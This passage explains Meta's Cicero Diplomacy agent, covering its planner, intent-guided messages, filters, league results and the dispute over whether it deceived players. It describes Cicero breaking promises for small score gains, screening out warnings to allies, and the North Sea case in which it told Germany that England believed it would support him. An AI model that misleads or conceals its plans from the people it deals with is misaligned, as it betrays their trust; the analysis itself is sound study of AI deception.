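### Choosing a move

The six separate predictions leave out agreements the other players may have made among themselves. Suppose Cicero is playing Austria and predicts a 50% chance that Turkey will attack Serbia and a 50% chance that Russia will support the attack. If Turkey and Russia decide independently, Austria faces a supported attack a quarter of the time. If they have planned it together, Austria could face a supported attack half the time, which is a good reason to defend Serbia.

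Cicero could not read the messages between Turkey and Russia, so it corrected for agreements they might have made, using the same kind of reweighting as in its self-play training. It drew 1,000 combinations of moves for the other six players from its separate predictions for each player, then used the self-play policy to give more weight to combinations whose moves tend to go together.

Cicero then calculated a total for each of its own candidate moves a and chose the move with the highest:

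total(a) = u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

Here u(a) is the move's expected score against the weighted combinations, and τ(a) is its probability under the anchor policy that takes the conversation as input.

Suppose Cicero is playing France and has agreed to withdraw its fleet. The anchor policy gives the withdrawal a probability of 60% and a surprise attack 3%. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by about 3, so the withdrawal gets an advantage of about 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points of the total score. Cicero attacks if doing so improves France's expected score by more than that.

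The same arithmetic applies to the false thank-you note. If the remaining 15% of the probability all went to Norway, Belgium would have an advantage of about half a percentage point. That would not make Cicero choose a serious blunder, but it could decide between two moves of nearly equal value.

The conversation thus had much less influence on Cicero's own move than on its predictions of other players, for whom λ went up to 0.3. Bakhtin and colleagues designed it this way so that Cicero could depart from what a person would probably do in its position when that move was poor. This also let Cicero break an agreement when it found a better move, which later became the main issue in the dispute over its honesty.

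### Turning the plan into an intent

Once Cicero had a plan, it guided its language model's messages with an *intent*, a set of planned moves for itself and the player it was addressing. Bakhtin and colleagues define a message's intent as the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make, on this turn and the next few, if neither said anything more after it.

Cicero's own part of the intent for the current turn was always the move it planned to play. In the Reddit session, a team member confirmed that Cicero always gave the language model the action it intended to take, but added that Cicero might hold back details from a player it was going to attack.

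For the other player's part, Cicero chose the move with the highest expected score for itself from among those the player might really make. A move qualified only if the planner and a second model each gave it at least a tenth of the probability of that player's most likely move. The second model had learned what moves people tend to talk about at that point in a conversation. It also filled in likely moves for later turns, which saved planning time.

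A fairly small language model could give good strategic advice this way because the planner supplied the moves. The planner's predictions allow for players who calculate carefully, so they include strong moves that most people would overlook. If one of these moves also helped Cicero, it could become part of the intent, and the language model only had to put it into words. Another team member, also posting as MetaAI_Official, gave this explanation on Reddit when someone asked whether the language model could choose Cicero's own moves, since it suggested good ones to people.

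Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero plays England and only its intent changes. Cicero asks France to support its attack when it plans to take Belgium with French help, and offers France support when it plans to help France into Belgium.

In another plan from the same example, England moves an army to Norway and a fleet into the Barents Sea, an aggressive move against Russia. Cicero tells Germany about both moves. It asks Russia whether an army in Norway would be a problem but doesn't mention the fleet. The question is consistent with the plan, but it would mislead Russia about what was coming.

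The researchers also considered richer kinds of intent, such as a particular tone or a third player's moves, but rejected them because they would have been harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose. As a result, Cicero had only limited control over messages that were not about specific moves, such as questions and explanations.

### Training the language model

The model that wrote Cicero's messages started out as R2C2, a general language model. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, had built R2C2 for chatbots that look things up on the internet. They trained it to repair deliberately damaged passages from Reddit discussions and from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of other text, much of it from the web. One half of the model reads the input and the other half writes the output.

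Bakhtin and colleagues then trained R2C2 on 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included conversations, which contained 12,901,662 messages, or about 320 per game. For each message, the model received the sender's conversations with all the other players, the board, the recent orders, the time since the last message and the sender's rating from 1 to 5. It learned to write the message that the sender had sent. During Cicero's games, the researchers always set the rating to 5 so that the model would imitate better players.

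Meta's researchers also guided Cicero's writing style. Before its first message of a game, they inserted two messages by Diplomacy experts into its conversation history, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the version with this guidance 73% of the time.

To make the model follow intents, the researchers needed an intent for every message in the training data. The records contain players' messages and final orders, but not what players were planning when they wrote each message. The final orders are a poor substitute. If England promises to stay out of the Channel and then moves in, labelling the promise with the final order would teach the model to promise peace when its intent is to attack. Players also change their minds after sending a message, so even an honest message may not match the final orders.

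The researchers' solution was to train a model to work out which moves each message was about, in three steps:

1. They looked for turns in which a player had probably lied. They used a message-writing model to estimate how likely it was that someone would start the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn". This gave each turn a *lie score*, and they removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.
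2. They trained a model on the remaining turns to predict players' orders from their conversations. Since most of these players had done what they said, the model learned to predict orders that matched the messages.
3. To label a message, they cut off the conversation just after it and added two invented messages in which both players confirmed that they had entered those orders. The model then predicted the orders as if the players had just reached an agreement, and these predictions became the intent.

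The lie score can detect only lies that were likely to provoke a complaint, so less noticeable deception would have stayed in the data.

The researchers checked the labels on 194 messages whose correct orders they had written down by hand. A basic version of the order-predicting model got 77% right. Starting from a model that had already learned to predict Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented confirmations raised it to 93%, and removing the suspicious turns raised it to 97%. The last step corrected only about eight labels, so its exact contribution is uncertain.

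*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), an outside study of Cicero, addressed a similar problem by having people annotate messages in a formal notation so that its researchers could compare what players said with what they did.

With these labels, the message-writing model learned to write about the moves in its intent. During a game, the planner replaced the labels with Cicero's real plans, and the messages tended to match them. But people rarely announce an attack to its target, so the model had few examples of honest messages written with a hostile intent. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that such intents sometimes put the model in situations unlike those it had learned from.

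To test whether intents improved the messages, two expert Diplomacy players rated messages for 126 situations from human games. They compared the full model with one that received no intents and one that received only the conversation:

| What the model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Especially good message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game information | 84% | 83% | 29% |
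| Conversation, game information and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Adding the intent had its largest effect on whether messages fitted the plan, raising the number that did from 105 to 117 out of 126. Information about the board had already prevented most false statements about the game, and intents increased the number of correct messages by only four. The two experts who rated the messages were co-authors of the paper and had picked the situations for being interesting, but they did not know which model had written each message. They rated the messages before any filtering, when about 7% of the full model's messages contradicted the plan and 13% contradicted the board.

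### Filtering the messages

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, which gave it many chances to make mistakes. A nonsensical message could lose it an ally and lead to more nonsense, because the language model imitated the style of its own earlier messages. Cicero therefore ran each candidate message through several filters.

#### Nonsense

The largest filter consisted of 16 classifiers, each a version of BART-large trained to tell real human messages from faulty ones. The researchers created the faulty messages by swapping the names of countries and regions, removing earlier messages so that a reply no longer made sense, and having weaker language models fill in missing words without information about the board. Some classifiers were trained to catch mistakes that Cicero's language model often made, such as miscounting units, confusing "can" with "can't" and giving bad reasons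 for a move.

The filter rejected a message if any of its 16 classifiers was confident enough that the message was nonsense. On 362 messages that experts had checked, it caught 83% of the nonsense. On the larger set of 1,448 messages that the researchers used to tune it, it caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages, including about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones. This is practical only because the language model can write another message, and at that rate it needed fewer than three attempts on average. In Cicero's games with people, the filter rejected 53% of messages.

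A filter like this could easily have left only short, safe replies such as "ok", so the researchers compared message lengths before and after filtering. The median length fell by 7.3% overall, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters.

#### Messages that contradict the plan

Cicero also checked each message against its own planned move. A model that predicts orders from conversations estimated the probability of that move with and without the message. If France plans to attack Edinburgh, for example, a message offering to leave England alone lowers the estimated probability of the attack. Cicero rejected any message that lowered the probability of its planned move by more than a small threshold.

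This check caught 13 of the 20 messages that contradicted the plan (65%) in a small test, which used 1,013 messages from five games. It also rejected 24% of the messages that had nothing wrong with them. The researchers had used the same messages to set the check's threshold, so the results are a less reliable guide to new games. In Cicero's games with people, the check rejected about 19% of messages.

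A Diplomacy expert reviewed the rejected messages from five more games that Cicero had played against itself. Most were not clear contradictions, but many were vague or badly written, and the expert thought the conversations were better without them.

#### Messages that cost too much

Honest messages can hurt the sender. If France tells England that it is about to attack Edinburgh, England will defend Edinburgh. Cicero's value filter screened for messages that gave away this kind of information.

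Cicero predicted how the recipient would play after reading each of eight candidate messages, using the same pairwise planning as before. It then calculated how well its own planned move would do against each predicted play. If the best and worst messages differed by at least 0.7 percentage points of the total score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero removed the three worst and picked one of the others at random. The researchers set these limits so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. They had Cicero pick at random instead of choosing the message with the highest estimate because they wanted to prevent serious mistakes without restricting the conversation too much.

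Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Cicero's combination of intents and value filtering as a way to conceal hostile plans. This describes the value filter fairly, although concealing an attack is different from promising not to attack. The value calculation did not favour honesty, so a false message that drew English units away from Edinburgh would have received a high estimate. The training with intents and the check for contradictions worked against such messages, but both were imperfect.

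#### Simpler rules

A few simpler filters blocked exact repetitions, insults, strings of very short messages, and about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game". The word list was needed because the language model had learned from human players to mention their lives and earlier games, and anything it wrote about these was made up. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages, these rules rejected about 15%, mostly for being too short.

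Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army from Apulia to Venice. Later in the conversation, it told Italy that it did not like the move. The researcher playing Italy pointed out that Cicero had suggested it.

### Deciding when to talk

Cicero also had to decide whether to send a message. It used a model trained on human games to predict when players message each other. But copying the average player would have made Cicero too quiet, since the top 5% of players sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average.

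The researchers therefore added two rules. In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it also tried to write to a player whenever its plan had the two of them attacking the same opponent, or one supporting or transporting the other's units.

Cicero's games against people allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, and it took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. To keep up, it ran a separate copy of the agent for each conversation and another that kept updating its orders. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the copy writing to England, because on a busy turn such interruptions might have prevented Cicero from ever finishing a message. As a result, a message to England could be based on a plan that did not yet take Germany's latest message into account.

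### How much the talking changed

If Cicero's conversations affected its plans, its final orders should have fitted better with other players' orders than the ones it had planned before anyone spoke. Bakhtin and colleagues checked this in Cicero's league games. They counted how often Cicero supported other players' units, how many supports between Cicero and another player changed the result of an attack or defence, and how many were for moves that the supported player really made:

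| Orders (average per game) | Supports given to other players | Supports that changed a result | Supports for moves that were really made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero before talking | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Cicero after talking | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Human players in the same games | 6.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Talking improved Cicero's coordination by about a quarter on the last measure, but the humans still coordinated clearly better. Cicero's early orders were never played, so the researchers compared them with the orders that the other players chose after talking. The improvement could come from Cicero adapting to the other players, from the other players adapting to Cicero, or from both.

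It is harder to tell how much the intents and filters helped Cicero win. The researchers tested different versions of Cicero in simulated games, each against six agents that imitated human moves and messages. The full version scored 32.0%. It scored 35.8% without the nonsense filters and 35.5% without intents or any filters, so removing them seemed, if anything, to help slightly. A version that sent no messages scored 13.7%, and one that sent about four times as many messages as usual scored 50.4%.

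The imitators probably responded to the number of messages rather than their content. In human games, players who write to each other a lot are usually friendly, and the imitators had learned this connection without learning to check whether the messages made sense. A version with fewer filters sent more messages, so more of the imitators were friendly to it. Against six copies of Cicero, the version without intents or filters scored 14.5%, almost exactly an equal share, and sending more messages made little difference.

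People would probably have been less forgiving of nonsense, but the researchers did not test a version without intents against human players. In the Reddit session, a team member explained that such an agent would frustrate the other players, who would quickly recognise it as an AI. Cicero's games with people therefore tested only the complete system, and the case that intents made it a better negotiator rests on the experts' ratings of individual messages.

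## Forty games against people in 2022

Bakhtin and colleagues entered the complete Cicero system in 40 games of a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The league was for fast "blitz" games with five-minute negotiations. Cicero had six human opponents in each game and played against 82 different people in all.

Cicero sent 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play, or about one every 50 seconds, but it split them among six opponents in each game. Meta AI gives an average of about 130 messages per game. A game that lasted until the end of 1908 had 16 turns with negotiations, so this comes to roughly eight messages per turn, or one or two for each opponent. Most people therefore had only a very short conversation with Cicero in any one turn.

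### The score

Cicero averaged 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the other six players share the remaining 74.2%. The result looks slightly smaller when compared with an equal share of 14.3%, since Cicero's average was 1.8 times that.

Forty games is a small sample because Diplomacy scores vary widely from game to game. In Meta's simulated matches, an average over 280 games had a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so the scores of single games typically differed from the average by about 28 points. If Cicero's scores against people varied as much, the standard error over 40 games would be between four and five points, and its lead of 11.5 points over an equal share would be about two and a half times that error. Luck is unlikely to explain that lead, but Cicero's true average against these opponents could be anywhere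 from about 17% to 35%.

Eight of the league's games formed a tournament with 21 participants, and Cicero came first. Participants could play up to six games, and only their best three results counted. This rule helps people who play often. Someone who scores 50%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 0% averages 21% over all six games but 37% over the best three. Only six participants played five or more games, and participants played fewer than three on average, so most had no bad results to drop. The tournament win is therefore weaker evidence of Cicero's skill than its average score over all 40 games.

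### What "top 10%" means

In its announcement, Meta wrote that Cicero had ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The condition matters, because 37 of the 82 opponents played only once. The list of every player's results in the supplement by Bakhtin and colleagues gives these ranks by average score:

| Minimum number of games | Participants, including Cicero | Cicero's rank | Cicero's position |
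|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 10th | top 12% |
| 2 | 46 | 4th | top 9% |
| 3 | 34 | 3rd | top 9% |
| 5 | 19 | 2nd | top 11% |

It is reasonable to leave out people who played once, because a single game is weak evidence of how well someone plays. Four of these people scored more than 45% and 13 scored nothing. Six of the nine people who finished above Cicero had played only one game. Still, Cicero is in the top 10% on two of these four lists and just outside it on the others, so the exact percentage depends on which players are counted.

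Only one person who played at least five games did better than Cicero, averaging 35% over 11 games. By the same estimate of how much scores vary, that average has a standard error of eight or nine points, so chance could easily account for the difference.

The ranking also slightly favours Cicero. It played in every game on the list, so each human always faced one strong opponent, while Cicero never faced a copy of itself.

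### How good the opponents were

"Human-level" could mean as good as an average player, a regular player or a champion. Here it means that Cicero did much better than the average player in one league. How skilled that makes Cicero depends on how strong the other players were.

A team member posting as MetaAI_Official said that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league, and that it included new players as well as people who had done well in other tournaments. But according to the same Reddit session, Markus Zijlstra, one of the paper's co-authors, played a key part in organising it, by getting people to play many games and keeping a good balance of players.

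One Reddit user, who described themselves as a generally poor player, said they had done better than Cicero twice and worse once. They thought the players' skill varied widely and that Diplomacy players wouldn't rank any of them among the best, although they later remembered some fairly strong players who had helped design and test the format. This is one person's impression, and the user said online Diplomacy is too fragmented for anyone to be sure. They also described the format as very new and niche, so few of the opponents can have had much practice at it.

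Regular players did better than occasional ones. The 18 people who played at least five games with Cicero filled 129 of the 240 human places and averaged 14.4%, while the other 64 people averaged 10.0%. The occasional players' low scores therefore account for part of Cicero's lead over the average opponent, but Cicero also scored about 1.8 times as much as the regular players.

These results do not show how Cicero compares with the best human players. Bakhtin and colleagues call its performance "strong human-level", which fits the results if the phrase does not mean expert level.

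### Five-minute turns and the end in 1908

Meta first planned to test Cicero in games with 24-hour turns, a common online format. A team member explained in the MetaAI_Official session that a single such game can take months, so the researchers could not have collected enough of them. They switched to five-minute turns.

The team member expected the longer format to be harder for Cicero. People send about as many messages per turn as in blitz games, but the messages are much longer and probably more complex. Opponents also have time to ask about a mistake, and Cicero's explanation could contain another. Andrew Goff, one of the Diplomacy players on the team, added that an AI would seem strange if it answered within five minutes at any time of day or night. Goff thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the most intense test, because players would have long conversations and still need to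 react quickly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has played a lot of Diplomacy online, argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022) that the format suited Cicero. Five minutes is very little time for a person to think, plan and talk to six others, while a computer can hold all six conversations at once. The fixed end in 1908 also makes attacking an ally more attractive late in the game, because the victim has no time left to respond. Mowshowitz thought that Cicero took this into account and that many people noticed it too late. In a recorded game he had watched, the human player seemed to realise only in 1907 that the game was about to finish.

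The argument about turn length is convincing, at least for conversation, since Meta's team expected longer turns to be harder. The argument about ending games in 1908 is less clear, because an early finish leaves less time for Cicero's weakness in long-term relationships to hurt it but also shortens the endgame, where careful calculation of moves should favour a program. Nobody has compared Cicero's results against people in games with different end dates.

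### What the players knew

WebDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some types of game allow AI agents. Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell the league's players that a particular game included one, and players could not see each other's usernames during a game.

The supplement gives two reasons for this. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and they expected that people who knew about it would try to find it and then treat it differently. In their earlier experiments with dialogue-free Diplomacy, several players said they had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. They often failed, but they might have done better with messages to read. Six people who agree to attack the same opponent can beat almost anyone, so a score from such a game would be a poor measure of the agent's skill.

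After the experiments, the researchers told everyone who had played with Cicero that it was an AI, gave them ways to get in touch, and asked those who were willing for consent to publish their conversations. Beforehand, the players had only the site's general notice, so they could not choose whether to negotiate with an AI. The stakes were low, since they had come to play a game in which anyone might mislead them, but they took part in an experiment without knowing it.

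In a discussion of manipulation elsewhere in the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues write that someone could use methods like theirs to teach a person a new skill or to cheat them out of money. Their list of possible safeguards includes laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings. They call for more work on such protections before anyone uses the technology in the real world.

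The team kept Cicero out of the chat that often follows a game, when players discuss what happened. Goff said in the MetaAI_Official session that they had considered ways to include it, including having a person write for it, but that every solution "felt like we'd be faking it".

No message sent during the 40 games suggested that a player thought Cicero was an AI. In a chat after one game, someone suspected that one of its accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. The NZ Herald reported that Claes de Graaff, who met Cicero in the August tournament, where it played as Franz Broseph, took it for an ordinary player with a joke username.

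This is a weaker result than passing a test in which people try to tell humans and machines apart. Nobody asked the players to judge, they had little time to wonder, and anyone who was suspicious had no particular reason to tell a rival. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed because players were under time pressure and people make similar mistakes.

### Where the strength came from

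Cicero might have won because it planned well, talked well, or talked a lot. The team never tested a silent version against people, so the simulated games come closest to testing these explanations. Each comparison covered 280 games, and the single agent played each country in 40 of them.

Besides the games against six imitators of human play, the researchers ran a smaller number against six copies of Cicero, which took much more computing. Here are some of the average scores, all with standard errors below two points:

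| Single agent | Against six imitators | Against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Diplodocus-High, the agent for dialogue-free Diplomacy | 11.3% | – |
| Imitator | 14.3% | 4.5% |
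| Imitator sending no messages | 1.1% | – |
| Imitator sending extra messages | 23.6% | 4.8% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

(The 25.8% in the second row is the same as Cicero's league score only by coincidence. A score of 14.3% for an agent among six copies of itself is simply an equal share.)

Without the value function it learned through self-play, Cicero scored about six points lower against both kinds of opponent. Planning helped more than self-play, since an imitation agent scored only 4.5% against six Ciceros.

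The value of talking is much less certain. Against six imitators, Cicero scored 18 points lower when it was silent, a drop three times as large as when it lost its self-play value function. Against six copies of Cicero, an agent that neither sent nor read messages still scored 10.5%, less than four points below an equal share. That was slightly better than the version that could talk but had the weaker value function, although the difference could be chance. Cicero's main strength therefore appears to be dialogue in the games against imitators, but planning in the games against copies of itself.

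Bakhtin and colleagues distrust the first conclusion because the tests without intents and filters suggested that the imitators responded to the number of messages and not to their content. The imitator's own results give an even clearer reason for doubt. Although it did no planning, its score rose from 1.1% when silent to 14.3% with its usual messages and 23.6% with extra ones. Against opponents that planned, the extra messages barely raised its score.

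The talkative version of Cicero in the last row is the most relevant to the league because it used the same timing rule as Cicero did against people. The researchers turned that rule off in the other simulations to make the comparison with imitators fairer. The talkative version won half of the total score against six imitators, while Cicero won about a quarter against six people in the league. That gap is a good reason not to use the simulations to estimate how much talking helped against humans.

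Cicero's messages may still have helped it. Mowshowitz calls talking a lot the core skill of online Diplomacy. People have limited time, so a detailed message suggests that the sender wants to work with the recipient, and players often go quiet with someone they are about to attack. Cicero could write to everyone, including players it was about to attack, so it was less likely to reveal its plans by going quiet. This fits what experienced players do, but no one has measured how much it added to Cicero's score.

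### Coordination with people

One measure of how well Cicero worked with people in the league games is the number of supports for moves that were actually made. Cicero averaged 2.6 per game, compared with 2.1 for its orders before talking and 3.5 for the humans.

Bakhtin and colleagues also calculated which orders Diplodocus-High would have given in the same positions. It would have supported other players' units 7.4 times per game, more often than either Cicero or the humans, but only 1.6 supports per game, given or received, would have matched a move that someone made. An agent that cannot read messages may support other players often without giving them the support they need. Cicero did better even before a turn's conversation began, perhaps because it could still read messages from earlier turns.

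Cicero thus scored about twice as much as its opponents while coordinating less with other players than they did. This suggests that its advantage lay mainly in choosing good moves, but the counts of support orders cover only part of cooperation. For example, two neighbours who agree to leave their border empty may both gain a great deal without any support orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded from new games that Cicero relied on strategy and that its communication with people was still limited.

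Mowshowitz thought poorly of Cicero's strategy and called its tactics mediocre. He based this on one recorded game between a human and six bots, which is much weaker evidence than the 40 games in which Cicero beat most of its opponents.

The league results do not show that people generally favoured working with Cicero over other humans, though Meta claimed in its announcement that they often did. Cicero had about a quarter fewer successful supports than the humans had, whereas one would expect it to have at least as many if players regularly preferred it. Some players may well have preferred it as an ally, since it was patient and wrote to them often.

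### Relationships beyond the current turn

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero considered only how dialogue would affect moves on the current turn, not later relationships. Suppose Cicero is playing France and has promised to stay out of the English Channel. Breaking the promise would gain a supply centre this year, but a human player might keep the promise because England would then be more willing to help against Germany two years later. Cicero's value function could account for the benefit of having fewer enemies on the border, which is visible on the board, but not the benefit of having been honest. The planner also could not choose to reveal a secret now to gain someone's trust for later.

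Cicero was also less likely than people to take revenge. In the Reddit session, team members explained that many players make bad moves just to hurt someone who has attacked them, while Cicero played for its own best score. It could still retaliate in a hopeless position, where every move led to the same score. Its choice then depended on the anchor policy, which imitated human play, and people often take revenge in such positions.

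The team presented this as a strength, and within a single game it often is. But Mowshowitz pointed out that the threat of revenge also protects players, because people hesitate to betray someone who might spend the rest of the game making them lose. Cicero's opponents thought they were playing with a human and presumably allowed for this risk, so Cicero was protected without having to take revenge. If they had known which player it was and how it behaved, they could have attacked it with less risk.

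The league's anonymity was a way to stop people from ganging up on an AI, but it also made it harder for them to learn Cicero's habits. Two people played against Cicero 11 times each, but because usernames were hidden, they could not easily use what they had learned about it from earlier games.

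## The dispute over Cicero's broken promises, 2022 to 2024

Cicero's planner gave no weight to a reputation for honesty, yet Meta presented Cicero as an honest player. In 2023, five researchers outside Meta examined records of its games and accused Cicero of planned deception. Much of the disagreement is about whether an honest promise only has to match the speaker's plan when it is made, or whether the speaker also has to keep it.

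### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues made their main claim about honesty near the end of the *Science* paper. They noted that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but wrote that they had reached human-level performance by controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They also wrote that basing each message's intent on the move Cicero really planned to make that turn "maximizes Cicero's honesty".

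The word "largely" allows for exceptions, and Bakhtin and colleagues noted that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. They did not report how often it broke its promises.

Mike Lewis, one of the paper's authors, made a stronger claim on Twitter in 2022, writing that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" because its messages matched the moves it was planning at the time. (To backstab, or stab, is to attack an ally.) Lewis added that Cicero sometimes changed its plans. This standard is lower than most people would expect from an ally, since Cicero could promise England peace in the first minute of a turn and attack in the fifth, as long as it was planning peace when it made the promise.

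### What Park and colleagues alleged

In *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) quoted both claims and argued that Cicero's games disproved them. The journal *Patterns* published the survey in 2024.

"AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions" defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. The definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, because it is hard to tell whether AI systems have them. The paper argues that, for judging risk, it is enough that a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. Its examples also include a poker program that bluffs, a video-game program that sends troops one way to distract from an attack elsewhere, and language models that repeat popular misconceptions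 because they imitate human writing.

Park and colleagues also say that an honest commitment requires the speaker to be honest when making it and then to keep it. They accuse Cicero of failing on both counts and call it "an expert liar". Their evidence is three broken agreements and one invented excuse. In the most serious case, they say, Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep.

That accusation goes beyond their own definition because it concerns what Cicero was planning, not just how it behaved. It would be very hard to test for most AI systems, but Cicero's promises can in principle be compared with the orders it was planning when it made them.

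### How the design allowed broken promises

Cicero could break a promise without planning to lie, because it recalculated its plan as it sent and received messages, then played the latest version at the end of the turn. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 in each turn with negotiations, so it might replace the plan behind an early promise several times before orders were due.

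Many agreements also cover later turns, but Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current one. The later moves in an intent came from a model that imitated the moves people tend to discuss. In the supplement, Brown and colleagues explain that careful planning mattered less for later turns because the future position was so uncertain. If Cicero promised to keep out of Galicia for a year, the planner had not worked out whether it could do so without badly weakening its position.

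Cicero's writing style probably encouraged promises like this. In one of the expert-written samples that set the tone of its first messages, Austria offers to keep two border regions free of armies and says it would like to help Germany in any way it can.

Each conversation had its own copy of Cicero, so a promise to England could also be based on an outdated plan. This can explain only contradictions between messages sent close together, because Cicero took at most about half a minute to produce a message.

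No part of the system kept a list of promises or treated them as obligations. A promise could influence Cicero's later moves only through the text of the conversation, which the anchor policy used to estimate what a human player would do. It lost that influence once it was too far back to fit into the model's input.

Cicero's design also made it less likely to tell an ally that its plan had changed. Suppose Cicero, playing France, promises England peace and then finds an advantageous attack. A person might feel obliged to warn England, or at least to stop sounding friendly. But Cicero's value filter tended to remove messages that would make the planned attack less successful, and these would usually include a warning. So even if the promise was sincere at first, England could go on believing it after the plan changed, to Cicero's advantage.

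Park and colleagues list training on a "truthful" part of the data among Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest. However, Meta used that part only to train the model that labelled messages with intents. The model that wrote Cicero's messages learned from nearly all of the 12.9 million messages in the dataset, including the lies.

### The price of breaking a promise

Cicero's rule for choosing its orders did give promises some weight, because it slightly favoured moves that the anchor policy considered likely. A promise usually makes the promised move more likely under that policy, because people often do what they have just said they will do. If u is a move's expected score and τ is its anchor probability, Cicero breaks the promise when:

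u(betrayal) − u(promised move) > 0.003 × log(τ(promised move) ÷ τ(betrayal))

Suppose the anchor policy gives the promised move a probability of 0.9 and the betrayal 0.01. The ratio is 90, its natural logarithm is about 4.5, and 0.003 × 4.5 is 0.0135. Cicero therefore breaks its promise once this raises its expected score by more than about 1.35 percentage points. The price changes slowly as the betrayal becomes less likely:

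| Anchor probability of the betrayal (promised move at 0.9) | Gain at which Cicero breaks the promise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 points |
| 0.01 | 1.35 points |
| 0.001 | 2.04 points |
| 0.0001 | 2.73 points |

These are small amounts compared with the value of a supply centre. In a game that ends with the players on 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the player with six scores 15.1%. Taking one more centre from the player with five would have raised that to 20.2%, a gain of about five points. Late in the game, a surprise attack with a 30% chance of winning that centre, and no loss if it failed, would therefore be worth about 1.5 points on average, which is more than the amount for the promise in the second row.

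The calculation uses example probabilities and assumes that both moves are among the 35 that Cicero considers. The rule also compares complete sets of orders, and a player with six units can keep a promise about one unit in many ways. If ten equally likely sets of orders keep the promise and together account for the 90%, each has a probability of 9%, and the penalty for breaking the promise falls from 1.35 points to 0.66.

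The calculation also assumes that λ, the anchor strength, stays at 0.003. Brown and colleagues multiplied the λ values in Cicero's planner by ten on the first turn and adjusted them for how uncertain the position was. If they did the same for Cicero's own choice, the figures in the table would be ten times higher on the first turn. On later turns, they could fall to a fifth of their listed values when the outcome was almost certain.

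A promise could also create the opportunity to break it. Suppose France and England share a border, and a French attack would gain France five points if England left the border open but lose it one point if England guarded it. Before they talk, Cicero, playing France, estimates a 10% chance that the border will be open. The expected value of attacking is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 points, so Cicero plans peace and offers it sincerely. England agrees, and Cicero raises its estimate to 60%. The expected value of attacking is now 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 points, well above the threshold of 1.35, so Cicero attacks. Cicero never planned to lie, but England is in the same position as if it had.

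### The four cases

Park and colleagues took two of their cases from the same game, number 438141, in which Cicero played France. The other two had become public in 2022.

#### The North Sea

*AI Deception*, Park and O'Gara's (2023) summary of the survey for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the order of the messages. Cicero suggested to Germany that one of them should invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea". After England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

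Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero offered England the alliance only after planning the attack with Germany. The order of the messages does rule out the most innocent story, in which Cicero made an honest alliance and later found something better. But since Cicero kept recalculating its plan, at least three explanations remain:

- The plan changed twice. Cicero planned to help Germany, then to support England, and then to help Germany again. In this case, the promise matched its plan when it made it.
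- The language model made a mistake. Cicero never planned to support England, but the model wrote a promise that contradicted the plan, and the filters missed it.
- Cicero planned the attack throughout, and the false promise got through partly because it made the attack more likely to succeed.

The third explanation is that the language model could have written the promise by mistake as one of eight candidate messages, and the value filter could then have removed the messages that might have alerted England. No part of Cicero would have had to invent a lie on purpose. The check for contradictions should have stopped a promise like this, but it was unreliable.

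When Cicero wrote to England, its intent included French and English moves but not German ones. Germany was to carry out the invasion, so Cicero's own orders may not have included any attack on England. Information about the German plan could reach the language model only through the text of Cicero's other conversations.

The last message to Germany is the best evidence for Park and colleagues' case. It connects England's trust with the attack, and a human who wrote it would be admitting to a trick. It is less conclusive coming from Cicero, because the language model received all of Cicero's conversations as input and so could mention the offer to England when writing to Germany. The model had also learned from human players, some of whom must have written similar things to their partners in a betrayal. The message shows that Cicero could describe the trick, but not what Cicero was planning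 when it made the promise.

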